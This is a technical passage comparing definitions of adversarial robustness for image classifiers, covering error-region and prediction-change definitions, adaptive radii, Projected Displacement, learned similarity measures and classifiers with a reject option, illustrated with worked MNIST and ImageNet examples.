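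The two-feature task, in which the oracle labels a pair (a, b) by the sign of a, shows where the definitions disagree. Take the positive point (0.5, 0). At an L∞ radius of 0.4, every point in the ball is positive, so all four definitions agree about any model that is right at the centre. At a radius of 0.6, part of the ball is negative, and they no longer agree:

| Model | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Suggala and colleagues |
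|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the oracle everywhere | failure | failure | no failure | no failure |
| Always "positive" | no failure | no failure | failure | no failure |
| "Negative" if a < 0 or b > 0.5 | failure | failure | failure | failure |
| Always "negative" | no failure | failure | failure | no failure |

The error-region definition is the only one that counts the perfect model as robust and the model that always predicts "positive" as not robust. The always-positive model makes an invariance error at (−0.1, 0), but the definition of Suggala and colleagues excludes that point because its true label has changed.

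This omission matters for the digit classifier certified at 0.4. Its proven robust accuracy of 87% means that its risk under the restricted definition is at most 13%, even though it makes invariance errors on about three-quarters of the digits. Ordinary test error would not reveal those errors either.

Suggala and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness do not conflict under their definition if the oracle is itself the most accurate possible classifier. In that case, minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of their risk yields a classifier with the highest possible accuracy. The result covers sensitivity errors and ordinary errors, but not whether the classifier responds to changes that matter.

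Diochnos and colleagues studied simple logical rules, for which they could calculate the risks exactly. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits and the correct output is "yes" when bits 1 and 2 are both on, but a model has learned to output "yes" only when bits 1 to 20 are all on. Changing the model's output takes about 10 flips on average, because about half of the 20 bits are off. Making it wrong takes only about one flip on average, because turning on bits 1 and 2 changes the correct output to "yes" while the model nearly always still outputs "no". The prediction-change definition therefore makes this model look about ten times as robust as it is. Find-S, a classic learning algorithm, often produces rules that are too strict in this way.

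Correctness can also be a very demanding standard. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of n uniformly random bits and proved that any classifier with an ordinary error of 1% is vulnerable to small changes. With 10,000 bits, an attacker who can flip up to about 117 of them can reach a misclassified string from half of all strings. They caution that the proof does not cover images.

### A radius for each input

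A definition can also avoid label changes by giving each input its own radius. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use adaptive regions because, they argue, a single large radius reduces accuracy where classes are close together, and a single small one provides less robustness than is possible where they are far apart. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, independently proposed a similar definition that uses balls.

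One definition starts with a reference classifier that gives each input its more probable label. Where data never occurs, the classifier uses the label of the nearest region of data. A model is robust at x if it classifies x correctly and gives the same label throughout the largest ball around x on which the reference classifier's label is constant.

No one has the reference classifier for a real task, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius from labelled data. Let ρ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest example with a different label. The radius is then

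r(x) = c · ρ(x), with c ≤ 1/2

Keeping c at or below one half ensures that balls with different labels never overlap.

They illustrate the idea with four points. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) belong to one class, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) to the other. A horizontal boundary at height 1 classifies all four correctly and passes a robustness test at a radius of 0.1, the largest the close pair on the left allows. But the boundary is only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), although the nearest point of the other class is 1.1 away. With c = 1/2, the adaptive definition requires a radius of 0.1 for each point on the left and 0.55 for each point on the right. The horizontal boundary fails this requirement, but a boundary that rises towards the right can meet it.

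A fixed radius that is too large is more harmful, because a less accurate classifier can then score as more robust. Suppose the data consist of two equally common inputs that have different labels and lie closer together than the radius. The most accurate classifier gets both right, but its robust error is 100% because each input is within the radius of the other. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of only 50%. Chowdhury and Urner proved that even a slight increase in the radius can make the most accurate and the most robust classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

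They also used the adaptive radius to add training data, by drawing random points from each ball and giving them the label of the ball's centre. With enough data, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on these points still becomes as accurate as possible, provided each input has a single true label. Chowdhury and Urner developed the argument further in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

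The adaptive radius depends on which images people have collected, so it can be much too large. On MNIST, half the average L∞ distance to another class is 0.495, but hand editing can turn most digits into other digits within an L∞ distance of 0.4. For a typical digit, the adaptive definition therefore requires a model to give the same answer throughout a ball that contains other digits. The radius does not depend on the model, though, unlike the per-image budgets that some training methods adjust according to the network's mistakes.

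### Projected Displacement

An adaptive ball changes its size from one input to another but still treats all directions alike. Muthukumar and colleagues designed Projected Displacement to measure how far a change moves an image towards other classes. For an image x and a change δ, the calculation works as follows:

1. Choose a varied set of training images from every other class. On ImageNet, with 50 images for each of the other 999 classes, this gives 49,950 images.
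2. For each chosen image t, find the direction from x to t, written as a vector u of length 1. This direction is unsafe, because moving far enough along it changes the class.
3. Estimate how far one can move in that direction before the label changes. The true distance is unknown but less than the distance to t, so the method uses half the distance. This is the normalization, g(x, u) = ½‖t − x‖₂.
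4. Project δ onto u. The projection, ⟨δ, u⟩, is the distance that δ moves the image in the direction of t. Movement away from t counts as zero.
5. Divide each projection by its normalization and keep the largest result.

In one formula, the threat of the change is

d(x, δ) = max over u of max{⟨δ, u⟩, 0} / g(x, u)

A threat of 1 marks the estimated limit of safe changes.

In the two-feature task, let x be (0.5, 0) and suppose the only negative example is (−0.5, 0). The unsafe direction is then (−1, 0), the distance is 1 and the normalization is 0.5. Moving x to (−0.1, 0) is a change of (−0.6, 0). Its projection onto the unsafe direction is 0.6, so its threat is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which correctly marks the change as unsafe. Moving x to (0.5, 3) is a change of (0, 3), which is at right angles to the unsafe direction and so has a threat of 0. This change is harmless, but any norm ball large enough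 to include it would also include negative points.

The result depends on the examples:

| Negative examples | Threat of the harmless move to (0.5, 3) | Threat of the label-changing move to (−0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | 0 | 1.2 |
| (−0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1) | 3 | 1.2 |
| (−2.5, 0) | 0 | 0.4 |

With the extra example at (−0.5, 1), moving x upwards also moves it partly towards a negative example, so the harmless change looks dangerous. If the nearest negative example is far away, the estimated limit is too large, so the label-changing move looks safe.

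Muthukumar and colleagues also define an exact version, which uses the true distance to the class boundary in every unsafe direction. They prove that the oracle always passes this version's robustness test at a threat of 1, so the test never requires a wrong answer. But it can still exclude harmless changes. In the two-feature task, raising b from 0 to a new value has a threat equal to that value, so the test covers (0.5, 0.6) but not (0.5, 3).

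### Noise, blur and weather on ImageNet

To test the practical version, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 150 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog at five strengths, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They treated the corruptions as safe changes and compared them with unsafe ones, which replaced a photograph with another of a different class. An L∞ threshold low enough to exclude the replacements also excluded many of the corruptions. Projected Displacement and DreamSim, a learned measure of how similar two images look, each had a threshold that excluded the replacements but allowed most corruptions.

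The table gives their results for one photograph of a lionfish, with each corruption at its highest strength. The last row contains the thresholds they used to separate low threats from high ones.

| Change | L∞ | Projected Displacement | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe change | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
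| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.48 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The noise is almost as large in L∞ as the unsafe change, but its Projected Displacement is less than a sixth as large. Noise points in a random direction, so it hardly moves the photograph towards any other. Brightness, contrast and weather changes exceed the threshold, even though a lionfish normally remains recognisable after them. This is probably because, as in the two-feature example, brightening a photograph moves it partly towards every brighter photograph of another class. Muthukumar and colleagues say that the strongest weather and digital corruptions remove most of the information in the image, but they did not ask people to label the results.

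Replacing the whole photograph is also an easy label change to detect, and an attacker can change the class by altering the image much less. Since a projection cannot be longer than the change itself, a change with an L2 size of 30 can reach a threat of 1 only if one of the chosen photographs lies within 60 of the original. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, which limits the threat to 30/65, or 0.46. Yet Gaziv and colleagues made people choose another animal 60% of the time with changes of size 30. At the same typical distance, turning a goldfinch into a pineapple with a change of size 19 would have a threat of at most 0.29. Most such changes would count as safe under Projected Displacement, so a model could pass the test by keeping its original label.

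Muthukumar and colleagues also attacked leading ImageNet classifiers at an L∞ budget of 16/255, then adjusted each change until its Projected Displacement was also at most 16/255, or about 0.06. The best model's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. They see this as a sign that the measure had excluded unsafe changes. But restricting an attack further tends to raise robust accuracy whichever changes are excluded, and 0.06 is so far below 1 that the restriction must have excluded many safe changes too.

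People can improve the threat measure by marking the object in each photograph. Counting only changes to the object lowered the threat assigned to an altered background from 1.4 to 0 and raised the threat assigned to an altered object from 0.68 to 1.78. In the experiments, a segmentation network marked the objects.

### Learned measures of similarity

Learned measures compare images by how neural networks represent them. One example is LPIPS, which Addepalli and colleagues used to steer attacks during training. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi had already used such distances to define a threat model in which the attacker may make any change that keeps the image perceptually close to the original. Perceptual adversarial training trains the classifier against those changes instead of changes within a norm ball.

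DreamSim is more directly connected to human judgement, because its developers fine-tuned it on a large set of people's judgements of image similarity. Nanda and colleagues found that images a robust network represents alike usually look alike to people, which also supports using learned representations.

The main weakness of these measures, as Muthukumar and colleagues point out, is that they are also vulnerable to attack. If an attacker can make a large visible change while keeping the measured distance small, the allowed region contains images of other classes. Some researchers have designed measures, such as R-LPIPS and LipSim, to resist these attacks.

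Even a measure that perfectly matched people's sense of similarity would not determine whether two images have the same label. People may find two photographs of the same dog very different if one has strange colours, and a 3 very similar to a 5 that differs by one short stroke. Near a true class boundary, two almost identical images can have different labels, so any fixed threshold on similarity can require a classifier to give both the same answer. This is what the proof that a perfectly aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier means in practice. Projected Displacement at least takes the class labels into account, but Muthukumar and colleagues accept, as a trade-off, that it cannot rank two safe changes by how similar they look.

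Learned measures are also harder to use in attacks and tests. The changes allowed by Projected Displacement form a convex region, and the threat of a change grows in proportion to its size, so halving a change with a threat of 2 brings the threat down to the limit of 1. DreamSim has neither property, so finding the nearest allowed change takes more computation and gives only an approximate answer.

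### Letting the classifier decline to answer

All the definitions so far require the classifier to assign a class to every image, but some images between a 3 and a 5 are ones people would not label as either digit. A classifier with a reject option can return ⊥ for such images, as the oracle does.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained networks to become less confident as an image moves away from its original. Their attack looks for the change that gives the network the most confidence in any wrong class. The training target for the attacked image is then a blend of the original label and equal probabilities for all K classes:

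target = λ · (original label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for each class)

λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ

With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target probability for an image's true class is 100% when the image is unaltered. It falls to 41% (λ = 0.35) for a change of a tenth of the budget, and at half the budget it is close to 10%, about the same as for every other class. When the network is in use, it rejects any image on which its confidence falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly.

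They proved that this can resolve the conflict between two inputs of different classes that lie exactly ε apart. Ordinary adversarial training pushes the network towards high confidence in both labels at both inputs, so the network at best misclassifies the rarer input. Their target favors no class at distance ε, so the unaltered examples determine the prediction and a network can classify both inputs correctly. On MNIST, they blended a 2 into a 7 and measured the network's confidence along the way. It was low for most of the intermediate images and rose again near the 7, whereas a network with ordinary adversarial training was highly confident throughout.

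A classifier can score well on such a test by rejecting too many inputs. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, point out that earlier scores did not penalize a classifier for rejecting an altered image, however small the change. On MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4, the method of Stutz and colleagues scored 75.5% by that standard and rejected only 1.8% of unaltered digits. But for 99.3% of test digits, it rejected at least one version altered by as little as 0.02, which a person would hardly notice. Needless rejections matter in a self-driving car, where a person may have to take over if the classifier rejects a traffic sign.

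Chen and colleagues therefore make the cost of a rejection depend on the size of the change, r. In their ramp version, the cost is

cost of rejection = (1 − r/ε)^t

With a budget of 0.4 and t = 1, rejecting an unaltered digit gives a loss of 1, the same as a wrong answer. The loss for rejecting a digit falls to 0.75 after a change of 0.1 and to 0 after a change of 0.4. In the step version, the loss for a rejection is 1 for changes up to a chosen size and 0 for larger ones. The attacker looks for the change that gives the classifier the highest loss.

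They recommend a curve for classifiers whose users have not yet decided how to penalize rejections. For each α from 0 to 1, the curve shows the share of test images for which the classifier gives the original label everywhere within αε and either the original label or a rejection everywhere within ε. At α = 1 this is ordinary robust accuracy, and at α = 0 it is the older score that does not penalize rejections of altered images.

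They also proved that rejection can help. Take any two-class classifier without a reject option and make it reject every input within δε of its boundary. At a given α, the new classifier's error at budget ε is no higher than the old one's ordinary robust error at a budget of

max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

With ε = 0.4 and both α and δ equal to 0.25, the new classifier rejects inputs within 0.1 of the boundary, and the formula gives 0.3, so the new classifier's error at 0.4 is at most the old classifier's error at 0.3. However, the new classifier performs worse on small changes when α is high. CPR, a training method inspired by this construction, reduced the total loss from errors and rejections on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, including under attacks not used in its training.

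Letting a classifier reject inputs near a true class boundary removes the pressure to make invariance errors, because it no longer has to call an edited 3 a "3" once the image looks like something else. But these scores still compare answers with the original label, so if the edited digit is a convincing 5, a classifier that rejects it passes and one that answers "5" fails. The proof also uses the classifier's own boundary rather than the true one. An excessively invariant network may have no boundary near the edited digit, so it would accept the image and answer "3", which also passes.

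### The case for small norm budgets

Norm budgets are easy to compute and compare, and they stay the same from one test to the next. A learned distance, by contrast, depends on the network used to compute it. Adaptive radii and Projected Displacement depend on the dataset, so adding images can change a test.

If ε is below ε*(x) and the model classifies x correctly, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree on every image that still has a label. Predicting another class anywhere in the norm ball of radius ε around x is then a real mistake. Passing a norm-ball test at such a small budget is therefore necessary for correctness but not sufficient, since a model may still mishandle larger harmless changes.

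Suggala and colleagues identified when optimising for the usual definition of robustness does not reduce accuracy. Their margin condition requires that almost no input lies within ε of a point that the most accurate classifier labels differently. When the condition holds, minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of the usual adversarial risk still gives a classifier with the highest possible accuracy. When no classifier with the highest possible accuracy satisfies the condition, giving robustness enough weight makes the resulting classifier less accurate.

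A test of this used points spread over two squares, each at least 1 from the line between them. With 30% label noise, no classifier could have an error below 30%. Robust training reached this minimum at every L∞ budget up to 1, but its error could rise above 30% at larger budgets.

Real datasets rarely meet the condition exactly, but a small violation raises ordinary error only slightly. Chowdhury and Urner proved that if a share q of inputs lies within the radius of the class boundary, the most robust classifier's ordinary error is at most q above the minimum. When every input has a clear label, a perfect classifier fails the robustness test on a share q of inputs, so the most robust classifier fails on at most q. Every ordinary mistake also counts as a robustness failure, so its ordinary error is at most q too. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found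 suggest a q of about 2.8%, which would limit the loss of accuracy to about three percentage points. On MNIST at 0.4, q is about 88%, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

Accuracy on unaltered inputs cannot replace the robustness test. Suggala and colleagues constructed linear classifiers whose ordinary error was within two percentage points of the minimum, yet tiny changes that preserved the label could fool them on at least 95% of inputs. The classifiers were vulnerable because they gave very small weights to many irrelevant features. Testing perturbations within a small norm ball exposes this vulnerability without any human labels beyond those in the test set.

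### The human judgement each definition requires

The definitions differ mainly in how often someone has to ask a person about an image:

| Definition | Near a true class boundary | Human judgement required |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | requires the new label once the class changes | the label of any altered image |
| Suggala and colleagues | requires nothing once the class changes | whether any altered image keeps its class |
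| Adaptive radius | shrinks the ball if a labelled image of another class is near | the labels in the dataset |
| Projected Displacement | limits movement towards labelled images of other classes | the labels in the dataset, and masks if wanted |
| Learned similarity | may require the old label if the classes look alike | many similarity judgements and a threshold |
| Rejection | accepts the old label or no answer, but not the new label | the labels in the dataset and the cost of rejecting |
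| Small norm budget | requires the old label throughout the ball | label-changing distances for a sample of images |

The error-region definition most closely matches what people want from a classifier, but an attack cannot ask people for a label at every step. An attack of 100 steps on 10,000 images would need a million labels. Testers can instead ask people to label only the final images, including some on which the model's answer did not change. The mistakes that people confirm then give a lower bound on the error-region risk.

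Definitions that use only the labels in a dataset are much easier to apply, but ordinary datasets lack the images that would reveal their mistakes. A modest number of human-labelled images could fill some of these gaps. If someone turns a 3 into a 5 with an L∞ change of 0.4 and adds the result to the dataset, the adaptive radius of the original 3 falls to 0.2 or less. If people agree that an L2 change of 30 has turned a dog into a cat, adding the new image to those used by Projected Displacement raises the threat of that change from a typical value below 0.5 to 2. An attacker could still look for label changes in directions that no one has labelled.
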